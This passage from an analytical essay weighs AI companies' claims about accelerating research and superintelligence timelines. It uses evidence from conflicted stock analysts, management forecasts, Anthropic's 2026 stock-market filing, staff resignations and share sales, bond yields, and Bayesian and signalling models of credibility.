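| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, when their clients most needed help. Investors seem to have trusted these analysts a little less than other analysts, though the difference in three-day returns could be due to chance. Any discount they applied was far too small, because the gap in returns grew to 18 percentage points within a year.

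The underwriters' analysts weren't simply worse at their jobs. At 12 of the 14 main banks, analysts did better when they recommended other banks' clients than when they recommended their own bank's clients. If the conflict of interest made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing this pattern at 12 or more of the 14 banks.

Michaely and Womack also considered honest explanations. The bank that wins the business may be the one that values the company most highly, much as AI companies attract people who expect AI soon. Analysts may also see their own clients as special and ignore how similar companies usually turn out. When Michaely and Womack surveyed 26 people in investment banking and investment management, 23 of them, including 10 of the 13 bankers, chose the conflict of interest as the explanation over the honest selection of banks with high valuations. The bankers'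 answers went against their own interest, but they were still opinions, and share returns alone can't separate deliberate bias from sincere overconfidence.

*Conflict or Credibility* defends conflicted analysts, arguing that their favourable reports could convey inside information that a company couldn't publish itself without legal risk. That may have been true in some cases, but the analysts' clients would still have performed badly on average in Michaely and Womack's sample. An AI researcher may have a larger information advantage than those analysts did, because outsiders can buy a company's shares and follow its results, but can't use an unreleased model.

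### Managers' forecasts and the chance of getting caught

Managers often forecast their company's profits, and an audited report a few months later shows how close they were. The working paper *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) analysed 955 such forecasts by 600 American companies between 1996 and 2000. It measured each error as forecast minus actual profit per share, with the result divided by the share price.

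They also estimated how hard each company's profits were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts. Outsiders can spot a suspicious forecast when profits are easy to predict, but if profits are hard to predict, a manager can blame a wrong forecast on bad luck.

The bias depended on the motive and the chance of getting caught. Where profits were hard to predict, companies in financial trouble gave more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones, presumably because their managers wanted to keep their jobs. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms gave more pessimistic forecasts than those in competitive industries, and such pessimism might discourage new rivals. In the published version from 2005, Rogers and Stocken also studied incentives from lawsuits and from managers' trades in their own companies' shares, and again found that managers' willingness to mislead depended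 on how easily the market could detect it.

Investors were good at discounting optimistic forecasts, but when managers forecast lower profits than analysts expected, investors at first took the forecast at face value. This bad news was no less biased on average than good news, and share prices corrected for the bias over the following weeks. Stocken suggested to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, that people may think managers who admit bad news must be telling the truth.

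People could make the same mistake with warnings from AI companies. A warning that seems to hurt the speaker sounds honest, but a warning about AI's power can also help the speaker's business, so someone who treats every alarming statement as a confession will trust some of them too much. It would also be a mistake to dismiss every warning as a sales pitch, because warnings can bring public anger and strict laws.

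### What carries over to AI timelines

Rogers and Stocken's finding suggests that AI companies' claims will be most biased where they are hardest to check. A company can more easily excuse a failed forecast of superintelligence in three years than a failed forecast that a model will pass a particular test in three months, because people disagree about what would count as superintelligence and the company may have new leaders by then. Stocken advises managers to explain the gap between a forecast and the result, which he thinks can build trust, and AI companies could do the same.

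The direction of the bias is less certain. Sponsored medical studies and share recommendations from analysts with conflicts of interest usually favour the product or the client. AI companies have reasons to bias their statements in either direction, as did the managers in Rogers and Stocken's study, some of whom gained from looking weaker than they were. The most likely pattern is early dates for investors and recruits and more cautious statements in documents for regulators, but only individual cases support this so far.

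The numbers from medicine and finance can't be applied directly to AI predictions. The 1.27 from medicine compares how often studies favour a product, so dividing a company's stated probability of AGI by 1.27 would be meaningless. An equivalent figure for AI would require many predictions by company staff and comparable outsiders, on the same questions and with known outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 60% against 76%, researchers would need about 130 predictions from each group. The collection of company predictions examined earlier has only seven graded predictions and no matched group of outsiders.

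AI forecasts also take longer to resolve. The managers issued their forecasts an average of about 190 days before the end of the financial year, so a researcher could collect hundreds of outcomes in five years. Forecasts of AGI may take a decade to resolve, and no auditor decides when it has arrived. Researchers could grade short-term AI forecasts sooner, but they might learn little from them about the bias in long-term ones.

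## What share prices, legal filings and resignations reveal

Anyone can name a date for superintelligence with few consequences. Signing a contract, swearing to a legal document or giving up a fortune has more serious consequences, so conduct can show what people believe when their statements can't. Anthropic produced much evidence of this kind in the autumn of 2026, when it first sold shares to the public.

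### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes its business, finances and risks. Anthropic published its S-1 in late October. On 2 November it amended the document to add new warnings, including one that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress from AI. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic had not designated any current model as past the threshold. The company also doubted that it could safely let Claude build new generations of models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became technically possible.

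Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if an S-1 contains an important false statement or misleading omission. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most the offering price of their shares, and Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Congress protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not forecasts in a company's first public offering.

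The same law encourages companies to list every possible risk, because investors sue over risks a company left out, not over listed risks that never happened. Anthropic's S-1 spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common, but Anthropic's is unusually long. Risks took up about 80 of 261 pages in an earlier draft, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

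The amendment is more informative than the length of the list. The October version already warned that AI might improve Anthropic's models faster than the company could make them safe. But it also said that much of the evidence came from "lagging indicators" and that Anthropic had limited ability to measure the acceleration, as Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'* reports. Lawyers' caution explains the general warning, but not why Anthropic added a specific one days later.

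METR's assessment might explain why Anthropic amended its S-1. METR published the assessment three days after the amendment, once Anthropic had reviewed it for redactions. If Anthropic had left the S-1 unchanged, investors could later have asked why it didn't mention what the company had just read. The amendment may therefore largely reflect METR's conclusion, in which case it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

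Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, which would make "may imminently" too weak. Such wording can be a legal problem. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for saying that its users' data could be misused when it already had been. Anthropic's threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so a company that was sure of reaching the required pace would arguably have met it already. The word "may" therefore suggests either real doubt inside Anthropic or very careful drafting.

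The amended S-1 is closer to Anthropic's private risk report from August than to the more reassuring public version. Legal liability may have made the company more candid, but the pace could also have risen between August and November.

A warning in an S-1 can still be good for business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan, because Anthropic says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. An investor who accepts that plan could take the November warning as good news. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

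Outsiders can't yet compare this with OpenAI's account. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, but Altman has signalled that the listing won't go ahead for now because of mounting safety risks, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Until OpenAI publishes an S-1, its claims about automated research come mostly from its blog posts, where mistakes carry much less legal risk.

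### What people gave up

AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees receive them in stages and lose the rest if they leave early. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had quit before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion in its last private funding round to about $2 trillion when it listed in November, so shares he gave up would have roughly doubled in value.

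Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, so he could keep the shares. His refusal is just as good evidence of sincerity as if he had lost the shares, because he expected to lose them when he refused.

When people make sacrifices like these, their warnings are very unlikely to be marketing, but the sacrifices are much weaker evidence that the warnings are correct. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping gave up jobs and savings because he had predicted that the world would end that May. AI researchers deserve more trust than Camping's followers because they have far better evidence, not because of how much they gave up.

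A researcher's personal sacrifice is especially weak evidence about when the singularity will come. Since Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his group's forecast has moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back, and his willingness to lose his OpenAI shares can't support both dates. Coxon's warning was also mainly about danger rather than timing.

Resigning can also look like a bigger financial sacrifice to outsiders than it does to the person who leaves, because someone who thinks humanity may not survive the decade has less reason to care about shares that vest in 2029. People may also resign because they are unhappy at work, want to speak freely or want to start something new. LeCun left Meta because he thought language models were a dead end, so not every departure is a sign that the person expects an early date.

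Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and nearly all of them stayed. This is weak evidence that they disagreed with Coxon, because staying pays very well whatever a person believes about timing.

### Share sales by staff

In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. The company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. Anyone certain that OpenAI would build superintelligence within two years, and that shareholders would profit, should have kept all their shares.

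Few people are that certain, though, and selling some shares is sensible even for optimists. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares and $200,000 in other savings. If the shares are equally likely to triple or become worthless, keeping them all has the higher expected value but leaves a 50% chance of losing 96% of their wealth. Employees also sell to buy houses, pay taxes or give to charity. Someone who expects a catastrophe might sell too, to spend the money first, so we can't tell from a sale alone whether the seller doubts the company or fears what it will build.

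Outsiders will soon be able to see when Anthropic's senior executives sell their shares, because senior executives of listed American companies have to report such sales within two business days. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a founder forecast powerful AI within a year while selling most of their stake, outsiders would have reason to question the forecast. However, executives often schedule their sales months ahead, which makes the timing less revealing.

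### What companies and investors pay for

By the time it went public, Anthropic had promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. Most of its cloud contracts can't be cancelled, and some oblige it to pay "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes. These contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic expects to need many chips, but it would need them for a successful ordinary product as well as for superintelligence.

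Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and had grown 45% in three months. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would take revenue to about $141 billion a year. Its contract commitments would cost $100 billion a year if spread evenly over nine years. Anthropic has other costs, and growth that fast rarely lasts, but the company could justify its contracts without expecting an intelligence explosion.

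However, the contracts concentrate spending in the early years. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. Its agreements with SpaceXAI run into 2029 and cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which it expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Heavy early spending would fit a company that thinks the next three years will be decisive, but also one that has more customers than it can serve. How Anthropic divides the chips between customers and research would reveal more about its expectations than the total.

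Share prices are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year on a $2 trillion valuation. The company then has to be worth about $3.2 trillion in five years. If investors at that point pay 25 times annual profit, and 30% of revenue is profit, it needs annual revenue of about $430 billion. Revenue would have to grow 45% a year from its current level, which would be extraordinary for a company of this size but wouldn't be a singularity.

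The same price would make sense if investors saw a 95% chance that Anthropic was worth $1 trillion and a 5% chance that it was worth $21 trillion. A share price is an average over possible futures, so it can't show which of them investors expect. It also omits the worst ones. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically, so investors choosing between them gain nothing by accounting for that outcome.

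Some buyers had other reasons to invest. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft put $26 billion into Anthropic through a private sale alongside the listing. All of them sell chips, parts or computing to AI companies, so part of their money is likely to return to them as orders. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told The Korea Times that some demand for the shares may have come from fear of missing out.

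### The interest-rate test

Bonds allow a broader test, because interest rates reflect the saving decisions of millions of people. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that an expectation of transformative AI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have even less. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. In a simplified form,

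real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction.

With impatience at 1% and the aversion at 1, the real rate is 3% if people expect growth of 2% a year, and 31% if they expect 30%. If they expect 2% growth but also see a 10% chance of extinction each year, the real rate is 13%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also present evidence that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. When they first published the argument in January 2023, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was roughly 1.5%, and they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

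That conclusion is sound if it means that investors weren't confident of such a change, but it doesn't show that they ruled it out. Suppose a bond makes a single payment after *T* years, and the payment is worthless to its owner if the transition comes first, because the owner is either dead or too rich to care. If the chance of that happening is *p*, the owner needs an extra yield of −ln(1 − *p*) / *T* each year.

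| Chance of the transition before the bond pays out | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors widely believed there were even odds of a transition within ten years, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. The effect of a 10% chance within 30 years would be too small to distinguish from those of other forces, such as government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations. By 2025 the 30-year real yield had risen by one percentage point, to roughly 2.5%. If AI had caused the whole rise, then according to the table, investors' estimate of the chance of a transition within 30 years would be about 25 percentage points higher than in 2023, but large government deficits and tighter monetary policy are more obvious causes. Borrowing for data centres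 can also raise rates even if every lender thinks AI is an ordinary technology.

To reduce this problem, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how yields changed around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a new model made investors think explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have risen. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), they report that yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, had become less likely.

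The fall in yields measures how each release compared with what investors had expected, so a very capable model could still lower yields if traders had hoped for a better one. Other news can also move yields. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed and investors rushed to buy government bonds. The median response was also negative, so one unusual week can't explain the whole result. But there were few major releases in those two years, and all of them came before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

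A more basic objection is that few bond traders have thought seriously about AI timelines, and those who have can't move such a large market alone. They also have little reason to try if they expect to collect their winnings only when money has stopped mattering. They could profit earlier if other investors came to agree with them, since a rise of one percentage point in yields cuts the price of a 30-year bond with a single payment by about 26%. But a trader who is ten years early may run out of money or patience first. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors don't expect a singularity soon, and weaker evidence that they are right. Superforecasters, who like bond traders had no stake in AI, badly underestimated it.

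In 2026, Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt was yielding around 8.5%, which Mowshowitz considers fair compared with other bonds. Lenders who feared extinction would want higher yields from every borrower, so comparing Anthropic's yields with other companies' can't show whether lenders have that fear. Anthropic's borrowing decisions may eventually be better evidence of what its leaders expect. Anyone who expects money to become abundant within a few years should be eager to borrow now at a fixed rate and repay later. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to use debt "at some point in the future", which sounds more like an ordinary finance plan than a bet on imminent superintelligence.

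## How far one company claim should move a belief

Bond prices combine the judgements of a whole market, but much of what AI companies reveal about their research comes in single statements. A company might announce that AI has doubled its pace of research. How far that should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the company would be to announce it if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

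### The ratio of two chances

The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if it is true / chance of hearing it if it is false).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 30% chance that AI has doubled a certain company's pace, which means odds of 3 to 7. They think the company would be 90% likely to announce a doubling if it had happened, and 60% likely if it hadn't, because it wants to look fast and might misjudge its own speed. Dividing 90% by 60% gives 1.5, so an announcement raises the odds to 4.5 to 7, a probability of 39%.

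If the company were careful enough to have only a 10% chance of announcing a doubling that hadn't happened, the same announcement would raise the belief from 30% to 79%. If it had a 90% chance of announcing a doubling whether or not one had happened, the belief would stay at 30%. A speaker's interest in making a claim therefore moves the ratio of these two probabilities towards 1, which makes the claim weaker evidence. It doesn't make the claim evidence against itself, because a company that had doubled its pace would also want to say so.

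Silence from the same company would be more informative than its claim. The chance of silence is 10% if the pace has doubled and 40% if it hasn't, so silence would cut the belief from 30% to about 10%.

Goldman (2001) uses the same rule in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of company-sponsored ones. If the drugs were equally good in both groups and the nonprofit reports were always right, a favourable conclusion from a company-sponsored report would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.15.

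The starting probability matters too. Like Thorstad, Williams asks for extraordinary evidence for the fast view because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history. A doubled pace is much less extraordinary, since the best score on Epoch's public index had already started rising almost twice as fast in 2024. The same person could reasonably start at 30% for the doubling and 1% for superintelligence by 2028.

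### Why interested talk is vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. They found that the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that talk becomes more informative as their interests get closer.

Suppose a company's true acceleration is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, and the company always wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.2 higher than the truth. If outsiders believed exact figures, a company at 1.5 would report 1.7. Outsiders would learn to subtract 0.2, the company would add more, and eventually outsiders could learn nothing from exact figures.

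Two broad statements can still be credible, though: "modest" for anything below 1.6 and "large" for anything above. Outsiders take "modest" to mean 1.3 and "large" to mean 2.3, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at exactly 1.6 wants them to believe 1.8, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by choosing one word over the other. A company below 1.6 does better with "modest" and one above 1.6 does better with "large", so both have a reason to be honest.

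If the company wanted to add only 0.05, it could credibly distinguish four ranges, but if it wanted to add 0.5 or more, outsiders could learn nothing from its words. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can only "babble".

A precise figure from a company may therefore be no more informative than the word "large". But the model assumes that listeners know which way the speaker wants to sway them, and with AI companies that is often unclear.

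It also assumes that a speaker loses nothing by lying. The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case, known as cheap talk, at one end of a continuum, and evidence that a speaker can hide but can't fake at the other. A company's blog post is close to cheap talk. A stock-market filing is further along, because investors can sue over false statements, and a benchmark that outsiders can rerun is further still.

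### What withheld evidence means

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who has several facts about a product and can conceal them but not misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Suppose there are equal numbers of products at each quality level from 1 to 5, and no seller discloses quality. Buyers assume a quality of 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s disclose theirs. Buyers then assume the remaining products average 2, so sellers of 3s disclose too, and soon only the sellers of 1s have any reason to stay silent.

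In another version, the buyer has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the best ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. For example, a company might run 20 tests, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publish only the top three, about 95, 90 and 86, which average 90. A reader who knows there were 20 tests can assume the other 17 scores are spread evenly below 86, and correctly estimate the overall average at about 50. That correction is impossible if the reader doesn't know how many tests there were. Milgrom leaves this case aside, but it is common in AI.

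Inferring bad news from a company's silence assumes that the company could disclose the evidence without harming itself, and confidentiality can make that assumption false. Everyone knew that Anthropic had redacted METR's report, but publishing the details might have helped rivals, so the redactions don't show that the missing evidence was bad for Anthropic.

When a company withholds evidence, it helps to ask whether it would have done so whichever way the evidence pointed. If it hides 90% of its impressive training methods and 90% of its embarrassing ones, its silence about a method doesn't indicate which kind it is. If it hides 20% of flattering aggregate figures and 80% of embarrassing ones, its silence about a figure multiplies the odds that the figure is embarrassing by four. Even then, an AI company's figure could be embarrassing because it shows progress that is too slow for investors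 or too fast for regulators.

Evaluators who have seen the evidence could help apply this test. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR notes that it did not examine whether leaving out the unpublished evidence was appropriate. A judgement on that would have shown outsiders how suspicious to be without revealing secrets.

### Costs that separate true claims from false ones

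*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how employers can learn from applicants' education even if it doesn't make them better workers. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would have only 0.5 left after paying for 1.5 units, so they do better taking the wage of 1 without any education. More productive workers would have 1.25 left, so they get the education.

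An expensive signal is informative only if it costs some people more than others. If education cost all workers the same, the more and less able would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it. For the same reason, a researcher's resignation is good evidence of sincerity but weak evidence about dates. Giving up shares is harder for someone pretending to be worried than for someone who means it, but it costs a sincere person the same whether they are right or wrong about 2028.

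To show that its claim is true, a company would need to do something that would hurt it much more if the claim were false. For example, it could let outsiders choose a set of research tasks, run its agents on them and publish the result. If the agents couldn't do the work, the company would fail publicly.

Spence notes that reputation can do the same job for people who are in a market often enough to care about theirs. AI company leaders speak often enough, but their reputations will keep them honest only if somebody grades their predictions.

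### An evaluator and ten colleagues

In the worked example, suppose an outside evaluator with access to the company's records agrees that AI has doubled the company's pace. The evaluator would have an 80% chance of agreeing if the claim was true and a 20% chance if it was false. The ratio of these chances is 4, so the belief rises from 39% to 72%.

Redactions and social ties weaken this evidence. Outside critics can't catch errors in data they never see, and evaluators who share the company's outlook may find the same weak arguments convincing. Money matters less if the evaluator gets it from several sources. According to METR's *Featured Research*, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and credits for running their models, as Anthropic has. If redactions and social ties raise the chance of a mistaken agreement to 40%, the ratio falls to 2 and the belief rises to only 56%.

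| Illustrative evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 30% |
| The company announces a doubling | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| An evaluator with few ties and open evidence agrees | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 72% |
| The evaluator has social ties and redacted evidence instead | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 56% |
| Ten colleagues then repeat the company's internal data | 0.95 each | 0.94 each | 1.01 each | 59% |

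The starting belief still makes a large difference. With the weaker evaluator and before any colleagues speak, someone who starts at 10% ends at 25%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%.

The last row uses a result Goldman proves about followers of a guru. A second person's agreement with the first adds evidence only if the second was more likely to agree with a true claim than a false one. This holds even if the two are equally reliable. Ten colleagues who read the same internal chart will mostly agree with it, whether or not it is right. Their agreement adds a little only because one of them might have noticed a mistake. Treating them as ten independent witnesses, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the belief from 56% to 99%.

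According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's assessment by writing, "Many of their conclusions match my own." His agreement adds little because METR drew those conclusions largely from Anthropic's data. It would have been far more informative if he had pointed to an error. Relying on the same data can also lead the company's announcement and the evaluator's verdict to share an error, which is another reason to prefer a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 4.

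A different kind of evidence helps more than the same kind from more people. For example, Kwa's estimate of Anthropic's uplift, which is based on merged code, adds more than a second staff poll would, although the code figure also came from Anthropic.

Goldman suggests that a novice can also judge two experts by how well each answers the other's objections, what third parties think of them, their interests and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best guide. Only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Anyone can likewise check a forecast about next year's models once the year is over, but nobody can check a forecast of a singularity in time to use it in choosing an expert.

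He also warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders in order to attract funding, so agreement within the field is less reassuring. That could apply to AI safety as well as AI companies.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Even good evidence of a doubling falls far short of showing that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2028. The table splits that claim into four links. The probabilities are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and each is conditional on the links above it holding.

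| Link | Cautious person | Believer in the fast view |
|---|---|---|
| AI has doubled the company's pace | 56% | 90% |
| AI can do nearly all AI research without people by the end of 2027 | 25% | 60% |
| That research could produce superintelligence by the end of 2028 | 20% | 60% |
| No pause, accident or shortage pushes it past 2028 | 70% | 80% |
| All four | 2% | 26% |

The two people's answers differ by a factor of 13. The third link contributes a factor of 3, the second 2.4, the first 1.6 and the last only 1.1. Proof that the pace had doubled would raise the cautious person's answer from 2% to 3.5%, while proof that automated research could produce superintelligence in time would raise it to about 10%.

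Company claims mostly concern the first link and, to some extent, the second. The third depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, whether experiments become a bottleneck, and how short each round of improvement can get. Access to unreleased models gives a company only limited help with those questions, because nobody has yet seen AI do nearly all the research.

The announcement and the evaluator's verdict still matter. Before them, the cautious person gave the doubling a 30% chance, which put the probability of the whole chain at about 1%. That probability is now almost twice as high, and someone responsible for preparing for disasters should care about the increase, even though superintelligence by 2028 remains unlikely on these numbers.

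Chains like this can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten links at 80% each multiply to 11%, but that is too low if the later links are nearly certain once the earlier ones have held, as they may be. The table covers only one route. Another company might get there first, or the doubling might come next year instead. If the cautious person gives superintelligence by 2028 a 0.5% chance even if no doubling has happened so far, that adds about 0.2 percentage points to their estimate.

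### Three real statements

The same five questions help estimate the ratio for any statement. The table applies them to the Anthropic staff polls, OpenAI's goal for 2028 and Dario Amodei's September appeal.

| Question | Staff polls | OpenAI's goal | Amodei's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | The best internal model makes staff 12 times as productive on average | OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Companies should improve their models more slowly |
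| What can the speaker see? | Their own work with AI, but not the same work without it | Unreleased models, budgets and plans | Anthropic's internal results |
| What does the speaker gain? | Very little | Interest from investors and recruits | A reputation for caution, and perhaps slower rivals |
| What does being wrong cost? | Nothing | Some embarrassment | Stricter rules and worried investors, for no benefit |
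| Who has checked? | METR, which considered the polls very weak evidence | Nobody yet | METR has checked Anthropic's pace, but nobody can yet check the danger |

The staff have little reason to exaggerate, but they are unlikely to get the number right. An average can also be much higher than the typical answer. The forum post *wunan's shortform* quotes a comment on an earlier survey in which the median uplift among heavy users was 2 but the mean was over 3. Answers of 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 8 would produce the same pattern. If staff had an 80% chance of reporting a very large uplift when AI had doubled the company's pace, and a 60% chance when it hadn't, the polls would raise the probability of a doubling from 30% to 36%.

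OpenAI's goal is even weaker evidence. An ambitious company might announce such a goal whether it thought its chance of success was 30% or 70%, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The goal is also vague. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI's description of a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which today's models arguably do already.

Amodei's appeal seems to go against his own interest, since he made it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But he has worried about superintelligence since at least 2013 and might have made the same appeal in a year of ordinary progress. If he had a 50% chance of making it with a doubled pace of progress and a 25% chance without one, the likelihood ratio is 2. His appeal would then be better evidence than the invented company's announcement, although he was arguing for a policy rather than predicting a date.

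McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but anyone who opened the report could already see the gaps. He gave up almost nothing by admitting it, so his candour gives no reason to trust him more about the pace of research.

### Deference and dismissal

Deferring to insiders means treating their access to secret information as proof. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz asks why METR's findings surprised so many people, when insiders had long said that their secret information pointed to short timelines. Those warnings deserved some weight, but many of the insiders had probably expected fast progress before they saw any secret information, so they might have said much the same whatever it showed. METR's conclusion deserved more weight because its staff had not expected a large acceleration, and people are less likely to find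 a large effect by mistake when they expect a small one.

Dismissing a claim means treating the speaker's stake in it as proof that it is false. Williams rejects the comparison between AI leaders and Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, because AI verifiably works in many fields. In the forum discussion that wunan started, one commenter responded to the reported twofold uplift with "I basically just don't believe it" and cited METR's 2025 trial with programmers. But even if we discount the uplift by as much as that trial suggests, the staff would still be a third faster with AI.

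Readers can also wrongly dismiss a claim because the company argued for it badly. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. But METR's own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion even though it rejected the argument.
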